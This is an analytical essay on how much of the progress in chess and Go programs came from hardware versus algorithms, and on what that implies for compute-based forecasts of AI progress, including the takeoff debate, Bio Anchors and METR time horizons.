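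Some readers raised a different objection to a similar graph from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. According to the center's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), they argued that a linear rise in Elo really represents an exponential rise in quality. The Elo formula partly supports this, since every 47 extra rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.31, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in odds. But a jump measured in years is the same size on either scale. A jump equal to four years of progress at the usual rate is 188 extra Elo points, or about a threefold rise in odds.

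Other readers complained that the graph left out AlphaZero, and the Swedish list has a similar gap. It compares programs on standard computers, so it could not include Deep Blue. Deep Blue's performance rating in 1997 was about 2,875, and the best program on the Swedish list passed that level in 2006, so Deep Blue was roughly nine years ahead of ordinary computers. Hippke's experiment with a slowed-down Stockfish gave a similar estimate, that PC programs in 1997 were about ten years from Kasparov's level. Deep Blue's rating is based on only six games, which leaves a margin of more than 200 points either way, so its lead could have been anywhere from about 5 to 14 years. The Swedish ratings also may not match human ones.

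Deep Blue was on schedule by the trend of earlier chess machines, though about nine years early by the other trend. Belle played at about 2,300 in the early 1980s, and Hsu gives Deep Thought a rating above 2,650 in 1988, a rise of roughly 50 to 70 points a year. In 1989 Deep Thought's builders rated it 350 points below Kasparov. Eight years later, Deep Blue's result against him corresponded to a rating about 60 points above his, a gain of 410 points, or 51 a year.

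### Three trend lines for AlphaGo

AI Impacts did not include Go among its case studies, but its list of research projects, quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, describes the jump in Go ratings "adjusted for hardware" as a particularly important case to check. The group's timeline, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), estimates that programs passed human beginners by 1987 and the best humans in 2017. Scott Alexander, in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, reads Grace's graphs as showing gradual progress followed by a big leap with AlphaGo.

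Games between programs and people give an estimate of the size of that leap. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, puts these games on one scale, where one amateur grade equals one handicap stone and a top professional equals an amateur 9 dan. Amateur grades run from 30 kyu, the weakest, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. In late 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against players of about 6 dan who gave it eleven stones, which puts it near 6 kyu. By 2015 the best commercial programs had reached 6 dan, eleven grades higher. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 put it at 9 dan or above, a gain of at least three more grades in about a year.

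| Trend before AlphaGo | Rate | When AlphaGo arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2015 | 11 grades in 18 years | About 4 years early |
| 2011 to 2015, from Zen at 5 dan | 1 grade in 4 years | About 11 years early |
| Forecast made in 2011 from the trend at that time | Best humans due to lose in 2015 | About 1 year late |

The last row is a forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, which Brundage cites. AlphaGo was a substantial jump by AI Impacts' definition only if the trend starts in 2011, after which progress had slowed.

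The data aren't good enough to show which line is right. Different servers and countries award ranks differently, and an error of one grade would change the middle row a lot. If the best programs had reached 7 dan by 2015, AlphaGo would have been about 3 years early instead of 11. The programs also ran on very different machines, from two-core laptops in November 2014 to AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in October 2015. Brundage proposed tracking separate records for programs with small and large budgets, because a graph that mixes them can show a jump when only the budget has changed.

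### Spending, algorithms and the human level

A one-time rise in spending can produce a jump in playing strength without any new idea. Hsu pointed out that at least one IBM computer of Deep Blue's type had more than 4,000 processors, while Deep Blue had 30. With enough money, he wrote, someone could have built a chess machine more than a hundred times as fast without designing faster chips. That is almost seven doublings of speed, worth about 220 rating points at the 33 points per doubling estimated from Fritz's games. The actual gain would be somewhat smaller because the parallel search wasted much of its speed. Repeating the gain would require multiplying the budget by a hundred again.

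A new algorithm can produce a jump on existing hardware, and it can release gains from hardware that older methods could not use. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. If speeds doubled every two years, programmers had three doublings they could barely use. Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006, could use them. MoGo gained 243 to 392 points per doubling in self-play when it ran few simulations. At that rate, three doublings were worth roughly 700 to 1,200 points, and less against other opponents. A comparison of programs from before and after 2006 would show an abrupt gain that needed both the new method and the accumulated speed.

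Steady progress can also look sudden when it passes the human level. On computer-go.info's scale, only two and two-thirds stones separate the weakest professional from the strongest. By 2015 programs had gained eleven grades since 1997 and had about three to go. That year people could still truthfully say that no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, which made the remaining distance seem huge. Chess programs took longer to cross the human range, about 49 years from beginner level to the top of the Swedish list's comparison with human ratings, though AI Impacts found no good source for the starting point.

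Deep Blue's win is mostly an example of steady progress passing the human level. Hsu wrote that one of his original aims was to speed up a machine like Belle a thousandfold, and Deep Blue's average speed in the 1997 match was almost 800 times Belle's. IBM's spending on extra hardware, with chess knowledge built into it, explains why its machine passed the human level about nine years before a PC did.

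AlphaGo owed more to a new algorithm than to extra hardware. In the hardware tests, going from a single machine with eight GPUs to many machines added 250 points of its 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone. Rivals were also gaining from neural networks before DeepMind announced its result. Facebook's program improved by two or three dan within months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because of neural networks. Brundage attributes part of AlphaGo's lead to effort, since DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project and Facebook had one or two.

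Go programs with ordinary budgets caught up with AlphaGo in about three years. If spending alone had produced its lead, they should have needed many years, as PC chess programs did. By 2019 KataGo, trained on fewer than 30 GPUs, was stronger than ELF, which had already beaten leading professionals. KataGo used better methods than the AlphaGo of 2016, so the comparison doesn't show how much AlphaGo's own methods contributed, but it does show that the new methods kept their advantage on a small budget.

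### What forecasters said beforehand

In chess, forecasters who extrapolated from search speed came close. Thompson's rough calculation in the early 1980s suggested that a machine would need to search 12 or 13 plies to beat the world champion, and Deep Blue's builders estimated that they needed about 150 million positions a second. Deep Blue searched 12.2 plies at 126 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

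Around 1991, Schaeffer noted that most experts expected a machine to beat the world champion before 2000, but he argued that several obstacles would make it difficult to beat Kasparov that decade. He wrote that a program treats all draws alike, so it misses chances to set problems for its opponent, and that human players study its old games and prepare openings against it. He also expected chess programs to share Chinook's trouble with long-term plans, and thought that some simple positions would remain too hard for them even if they ran a thousand times faster.

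Schaeffer was wrong about the date but right about much of the difficulty. Deep Blue won with only 18 to 31 times the speed of the 1991 version of Deep Thought 2, far less than a thousandfold increase. But after 1996 its builders had concluded that speed alone was not enough, and they gave knowledge priority in the new chip. Schaeffer had also pictured Kasparov waiting patiently for mistakes over a 24-game match, but the 1997 match had only six games, which gave Kasparov much less time to find the machine's weaknesses.

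Forecasts for Go were less consistent. Hsu wrote in 1999 that the game might be well beyond computers' reach in the near future. A professional first lost an even game on a full board sixteen years later, but "near future" is too vague to judge whether he was right. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, expected a win over top professionals to take another decade or more. The poker researcher Michael Bowling told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Yamashita's extrapolation missed by one year, but Brundage thinks a new forecast in early 2015 would have given a later date, because progress had slowed.

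Brundage made a similar forecast just before the Lee Sedol match. He extrapolated the hardware results from 2 seconds per move to about 5 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings. At 56 points per doubling, the extra time would raise the distributed program's rating from 3,140 to about 3,540, close to the 3,500 he gave for Lee. He concluded that more thinking time alone might be enough, and that AlphaGo had a very good chance because DeepMind was also improving the program. AlphaGo won 4–1.

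Extrapolation from numbers therefore did better than arguments from unsolved obstacles, but the evidence is very limited. A method that is right half the time would be right about both chess and Go a quarter of the time. People also remember Yamashita and the Deep Blue team because their predictions were nearly right, while failed extrapolations get less attention. Arguments from obstacles did well in checkers. In the same article, Schaeffer was pessimistic about beating Tinsley, and Chinook lost its 1992 match against him.

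### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

AlphaGo also became evidence in an older argument about whether one AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario its supporters call "foom". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, thinks it could. The economist Robin Hanson debated him on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, driven by many people's inventions.

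In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson. On his account, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components, shared across a whole economy, to prevent any one system from pulling far ahead. AlphaGo Zero, built by one laboratory, discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it was simpler and stronger than its predecessors. Programs went from never threatening a professional to far beyond human strength in about two years, without any system improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted losing money betting against progress that fast.

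The best reply to Yudkowsky is that Go made this unusually easy. AlphaGo Zero could replace human knowledge with self-play only because the rules of Go determine the winner of every game. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system, but answered that people had still taken centuries to learn it. His two-year figure also has a misleading starting point, since programs were only about three stones weaker than the best players when AlphaGo appeared.

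Hanson's main objection, made on his blog Overcoming Bias, was that a small team working in secret can often make a large improvement to one product, while a nation's economy grows far more smoothly because it adds up a great many products. He thought a leap in Go was normal for software, and that an AI able to do nearly all human mental work would resemble a nation more than a product. He said that changing his mind would take a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI produce larger and more general leaps than usual. After AlphaGo Zero, he added that the program was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression, and that broad abilities would need complex combinations of many such tools.

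Hanson's argument is weakest on generality. AlphaZero used one method for Go, chess and shogi, and MuZero extended it to dozens of Atari games, so this improvement spread across many products at once. That is part of what he said he had not seen. But the trained programs remained narrow, because DeepMind had to train a new network for each game.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the contest between old and new chess programs, accepts that AlphaGo was a leap but thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates it. In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asked whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump on a graph of chess strength over time. They produced a small one, as Stockfish gained 100 to 130 points when it adopted a neural network in 2020, or two to three years of progress at the Swedish list's rate. Chess programmers had already spent decades refining their programs and testing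 small changes, so there was less left to gain at once. Go programming had fewer people and smaller budgets. AI Impacts gives a related economic argument that when people expect a large payoff from an advance, they invest until the effort has used up much of the gain.

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* records Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo combined mostly familiar techniques, yet "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". He is right that steady progress in techniques need not produce steady progress in the game. Go had also received some attention before AlphaGo, with growing numbers of programmers working on it full time from about 1990. But the small jump in chess suggests that the size of a jump depends on how much work has already gone into a field. If so, the disagreement is about whether the abilities that matter most will resemble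 Go in 2015 or chess in 2020.

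## How should these shares of credit change forecasts of jumps from more computing power?

The computer scientist Rich Sutton used chess and Go as his first two examples when he argued that, across AI, methods built on computing power beat methods built on human expertise in the long run. Many people read this as a forecast that more computing power will keep producing large jumps, but that forecast depends on how much of the past gains came from computing power.

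### The bitter lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) starts from the falling price of computation. A researcher's computer hardly changes over the few years of a project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. This helps at first, but over a longer period computers become far more powerful. The handcrafted knowledge then stops helping or gets in the way, and a general method that can use the extra power overtakes it. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

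The order of events in games mostly fits Sutton's account. Stockfish replaced its handwritten rules with a neural network, and AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and handmade inputs that AlphaGo had used. But Sutton leaves out Deep Blue's evaluation patterns, of which there were about 8,000, when he describes its method as simpler and based on search. He also writes that efforts to use human knowledge in Go proved "irrelevant, or worse", although the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol started by imitating people.

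In chess and Go, a program with substantial human knowledge reached the milestone first, and programs with less overtook it later. Anyone forecasting when AI will first reach some level therefore has to account for human knowledge, even if Sutton is right about the ten years after that.

Sutton also does not say how much a bigger computer helps. In a comparison on equal hardware, a better general method counts as software. AlphaGo Master, for example, ran on a smaller machine than AlphaGo Lee and was far stronger. That supports Sutton's view of general methods, but a forecaster could accept that view and still expect little from giving an existing program ten times the compute.

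The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that people were still doing the intellectual work, but in a different place. Image-recognition networks look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture because people designed them that way. Brooks thought that a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure, plan its training and label its examples, and he called it "sleight of hand" to leave that work out. He also objected that only very large companies could pay for the training, that chips were improving more slowly, and that specialised chips tied the hardware to one kind of solution. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, read him as denying that any of these successes came from pure search and learning.

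Experiments with game-playing programs have measured how much computing power some of this human work saves, and the savings are smaller than Brooks's estimate. KataGo's Go-specific parts reduced the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 2.6, and giving up the symmetry of the Go board increased it for AlphaZero by at most a factor of about 19. Both programs kept the convolutional design, which Brooks had in mind, so his estimate could still be right for that part.

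Brooks's worry about cost has held up less well in games. KataGo surpassed ELF with a fiftieth of the computation, and the Generals.io program trained on only four GPUs. But those savings came from people inventing better training methods, which is the kind of work he said enthusiasts for computing power were ignoring.

A commenter on Brooks's post suggested that good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. A rule that forbids certain moves can exclude good ones, but an extra input, such as KataGo's ladder results, leaves every move available. On that view, knowledge stops helping when it restricts the program, so a forecaster should consider what form the knowledge takes as well as how much there is.

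### What would ten times the compute buy?

Neither Sutton nor Brooks gives any numbers to base a forecast on, but there are some in the Stockfish experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Between 2013 and 2021, a good desktop PC became about eight times as fast (three doublings), and Stockfish's rating on the CCRL list rose by 379 points.

When the old Stockfish ran with eight times the computation, it gained 189 points, or 63 per doubling. At that rate, a tenfold increase in computation, which is log₂(10) or 3.32 doublings, would add about 209 points. A forecaster who credited all 379 points to the faster PCs would get 379/3, or 126, points per doubling and predict a gain of about 420.

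The forecaster's mistake is larger than it looks, because the 379 points measure only gains from software. Rating histories make this mistake easy because they don't separate the effects of new programs from those of new machines.

The next doubling of computing power should add less than the last. When Hippke slowed Stockfish 8 down in steps, the gain from each further doubling shrank by about 13 percent in the middle of the range and about 33 percent near the top. If the gain shrinks by 20 percent each time and the first three doublings add 189 rating points in total, the next three add about 40, 32 and 25. Ten times the compute from that point would add about 103 points.

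Better software can also increase the gain from faster hardware. In the invented program, faster hardware added 350 points with the better knowledge and 200 without it, a ratio of 1.75. The same ratio would raise the forecast of 209 points to 366.

| Assumption | Gain from ten times the compute | Expected score against the old version |
|---|---|---|
| All 379 points came from the speed-up | 420 | 92% |
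| The speed-up earned 189 points | 209 | 77% |
| The same, and each doubling adds 20 percent less than the last | 103 | 64% |
| The speed-up earned 189 points, and new software makes speed 1.75 times as valuable | 366 | 89% |

The forecasts range from 103 to 420 points, although they all start from the same two versions of one program. The forecast in the last row assumes that programmers have had time to write software that uses the new speed. On the day the faster machine arrives, the forecast is still 209 points or less.

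Splitting the credit matters most when computing power and software stop improving together. If PCs and chess software both improve over the next eight years as they did over the last eight, a forecaster can extend the old trend without knowing what caused it. But if a company suddenly spends ten times as much on computing power and keeps its old methods, that forecaster will expect too large a jump. If a chip shortage stops computing power from growing, someone who had credited hardware with everything would expect progress to stop. The Stockfish test suggests that more than half of the progress could continue, at least until programmers ran short of computers for testing.

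Thompson and colleagues fitted trend lines of this kind in several fields. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, computing power explained 49 to 94 percent of the variation in results. The Go figure is probably too high for forecasting the effect of extra machines alone. AlphaGo gained 56 points per doubling from extra machines, or 186 per tenfold increase, and even that may be too high because it was measured in self-play.

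### How forecasting models combine compute and algorithms

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI treat the problem much as Deep Blue's team did when it calculated how many positions a second it needed to match Kasparov. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, a report that estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with the human brain and, more speculatively, with the whole of evolution. She then asked when that much would be available. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes it, the model works with effective compute:

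effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

The first two factors determine how much computing power a company can buy. The third is how much less computation a newer method needs for the same result. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023, adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research and speed up growth in the third factor. Adding this loop moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

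In both models, effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox later compared them with data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Real compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, but Cotra had assumed that efficiency would grow only 1.3-fold. Measured in doublings, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall.

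Forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030.

Cotra's low estimate came partly from game programs. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 result fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She also used Paul Christiano's reading of Grace's six domains, including chess, which put the halving time between 13 and 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time because she expected progress on narrow, well-defined problems to overstate progress on a broad one. Her estimate of 1.3-fold growth a year means halving about every 32 months. The later figure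 of 3-fold a year means halving every 7.6 months, close to the 8 months that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates, with a range of 5 to 14.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to the choice of target. By 2019 AlexNet's score was easy to reach, and older methods could reach an easy target with modest computation, so a new method could not save much. In chess too, better software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 level of play than the 1995 level.

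The game evidence is therefore most relevant to the assumption that better algorithms multiply compute by the same factor, whatever the size of the computer or the difficulty of the target. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also uses effective compute. It assumes that the computation needed for a given AI task halves roughly every year, and notes that this neglects many important features of algorithmic progress. If the factor changes with scale, a model like this can fit past data and still misjudge the effect of a sudden change in compute.

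### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption on language models. Earlier studies estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By training small networks with and without the main innovations, the researchers could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding gains reported by others brought the total to less than 100-fold.

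Most of the missing gain appeared when they extrapolated to larger compute budgets. They trained networks of up to 29 million parameters, measured how quickly the older LSTM and the newer Transformer improved with compute, and extended both curves to the budgets of 2023. At that scale the algorithms were about 3,360 times as efficient. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352, and dividing the budget better between network size and the amount of training text improved it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes accounted for 88 percent of the gain, counted in doublings. Similarly, Neumann and Gros calculated that AlphaZero's networks were far too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them.

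With these numbers, compute's share of the credit depends on which factor is counted first, as it did for the invented chess program. Real compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the period, and at 2023 budgets the algorithms were worth about 3.5 more, for a total of 10.5. If compute is counted first, it gets 7 of the 10.5, or 66 percent. But at a small scale the algorithms may have been worth only a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. If the algorithms are counted first at that scale, compute gets the other 9.2, or 88 percent.

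Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond the budgets they tested, and they acknowledge that tuning large LSTMs more carefully could shrink the gap. Their reconstruction also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Their broad result is still plausible because it matches what happened when old and new chess programs ran on computers of different speeds.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, seem to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with the LSTM. The same models have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer, so their growth rate by that measure is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63 percent trend is mostly predicting that budgets will keep growing.

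*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea to an extreme, in which an algorithm helps only as long as there is enough training compute to use it. A simple version is

capability = T × min(A, T),

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Let T be 100 and A be 50, for a capability of 5,000. If researchers raise A to 1,000 and leave compute alone, capability only doubles, to 10,000. If they then also raise T tenfold, it reaches 1,000,000, a hundred times as much. In such a world, a jump in compute can release years of stored algorithmic progress at once. Go had the opposite case in 2006, when a new search method released the value of hardware that the older programs could barely use.

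The paper offers another explanation for the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large budgets because budgets were growing, and might find ones that favour small budgets if compute stopped growing. Chess gives some support to both ideas. Programmers tuned Stockfish for fast machines, yet newer versions were also far stronger when they searched few positions.

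Direct comparisons of finished language models are rarer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. One pair of models from different companies cannot show whether the compute saving came from better algorithms or better data, and the paper had too few models to test whether the saving grows with scale.

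Compute spent on answering questions complicates the comparison further. In Hex, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching from conventional language models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in training compute. A company can produce such a jump without a larger training run, but each answer then costs much more. Cotra's model did not include this kind of compute. Astral Codex Ten connects its arrival around 2024 with a visible bend in the growth of AI abilities, though it doesn't attribute much of her error to the bend.

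### What the current pace implies

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. That is faster than the doubling time of about 131 days (4.3 months) that METR (2026) estimated in January. The longest horizon for a public model is now 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but it had not slowed as of November.

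The Stockfish arithmetic also applies here, using Epoch's growth rates. Suppose the time horizon H grows as a power of compute, H ∝ C^k. A forecaster who credits all the growth to real compute, which grew 3.6-fold a year, gets k = log 10 / log 3.6, or 1.8. Ten times the compute then multiplies the horizon by about 64, from 27 hours to roughly 1,700, or ten months of full-time work. A forecaster who also credits algorithms uses the 10.7-fold growth of effective compute and gets k = 0.97. Ten times the compute then multiplies the horizon by about nine, to some 250 hours, or six weeks.

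Even the smaller figure could be too high, since the compute used for answering also grew and Epoch's rates cover the years before METR's latest measurements. It could be too low if better algorithms depend on more compute. A cleaner test would be to train an old design with ten times its original compute and measure its time horizon, but nobody has published one.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are also not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth is therefore a poor guide to what the next tenfold increase will take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent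 in every analysis, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour figure.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI now speeds up the search for better algorithms, the loop in Davidson's model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers only one company, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns.

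Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from that doubling to the speed-up in researchers' labour it would require. Effective compute is training compute times the gains from better algorithms, so the two growth rates add. If the total rate doubles and training compute grows as before, algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes that both matter equally, so the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses an acceleration of 2 to 3 times, which requires labour to speed up by 2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times.

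Chess programming is relevant to her assumption about experiments, since Stockfish's developers need huge numbers of test games to confirm a small gain. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, the speed of discovery would grow only with the cube root of labour, so ten times the labour would make algorithms improve 2.2 times as fast instead of 3.2. Giving experiments this much weight would also make extra compute more valuable, because it would be used for experiments as well as training.

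### Where games are a poor guide

Training compute could replace human examples in games because games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play them quickly. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's rule that computing power and general methods keep winning, but asks which other problems are similar enough to search and learning for the rule to hold.

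The gains from more computing power in games probably overstate the gains in work where results are slow, expensive or open to dispute. A drug-design program, for example, cannot run millions of clinical trials the way a chess program can play millions of games against itself. Games can also understate the value of computing power, because draws limit how far a chess rating can rise, and most work has no such limit.

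Mathematics and software resemble Go in that computers can check the results. A proof checker can confirm a proof line by line, and a test suite can run a program and report whether it works. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, explains that this automatic checking is why reinforcement learning has driven gains in both fields. By late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had left open for decades. The lesson of Go has extended to these two fields despite sceptics' doubts, even though both are far broader than any game and have no fixed list of moves.

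Evidence from work that is harder to check is weaker and more mixed. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so ability is growing there too, though nobody has yet measured how fast.

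METR's tasks are closer to games than most office work is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's earlier set as self-contained, clearly specified and scored automatically, and reports that models did worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a horizon of roughly three hours on this work, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

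Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at a success rate of 80 percent, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is widening. That would be a problem for forecasters who use compute to predict time horizons, and then use those horizons to predict how much research AI will do. Still, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled in seven months, so performance on real work is improving quickly from a lower level.

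### Questions to ask about a claimed jump

When someone claims that more computing power will produce a jump, or already has, asking these questions reveals most of the mistakes that can come from relying on the record of game-playing programs.

1. **Which compute grew?** Ten times as much for training, for answering and for experiments have different effects and different bills. AlphaGo Zero used far less than its predecessors in play and more in training, so either figure alone would mislead.
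2. **Has anyone run the old method on the new budget?** The invented program shows how much can hide in a missing cell of the table. Without that test, a forecaster should give a range for hardware's share, and the range will often be wide.
3. **How close is the method to the end of its returns?** A rate measured over the last three doublings may not hold for the next three. A few runs at smaller budgets can show whether the gains are already shrinking.
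4. **Which baseline and which target did the estimate use?** Algorithms look better against an old baseline or a hard target. Someone who takes the rate from one comparison and applies it to another can predict growth that never arrives.
5. **Can the buyer repeat the increase?** A jump bought with a one-time rise in spending, such as a much larger Deep Blue would have been, should not go into a yearly growth rate.
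6. **Are better algorithms waiting for compute, or is compute waiting for better algorithms?** In the first case a larger budget could bring more than the trend suggests. In the second, the jump will come from a new idea, and it may run on hardware that people already own.
7. **How does anyone know that the answer is right?** Where a computer can check it, self-training can turn compute into practice, as it did in Go. Elsewhere the forecaster needs evidence from that kind of work, because a rate from chess or coding may not carry over.
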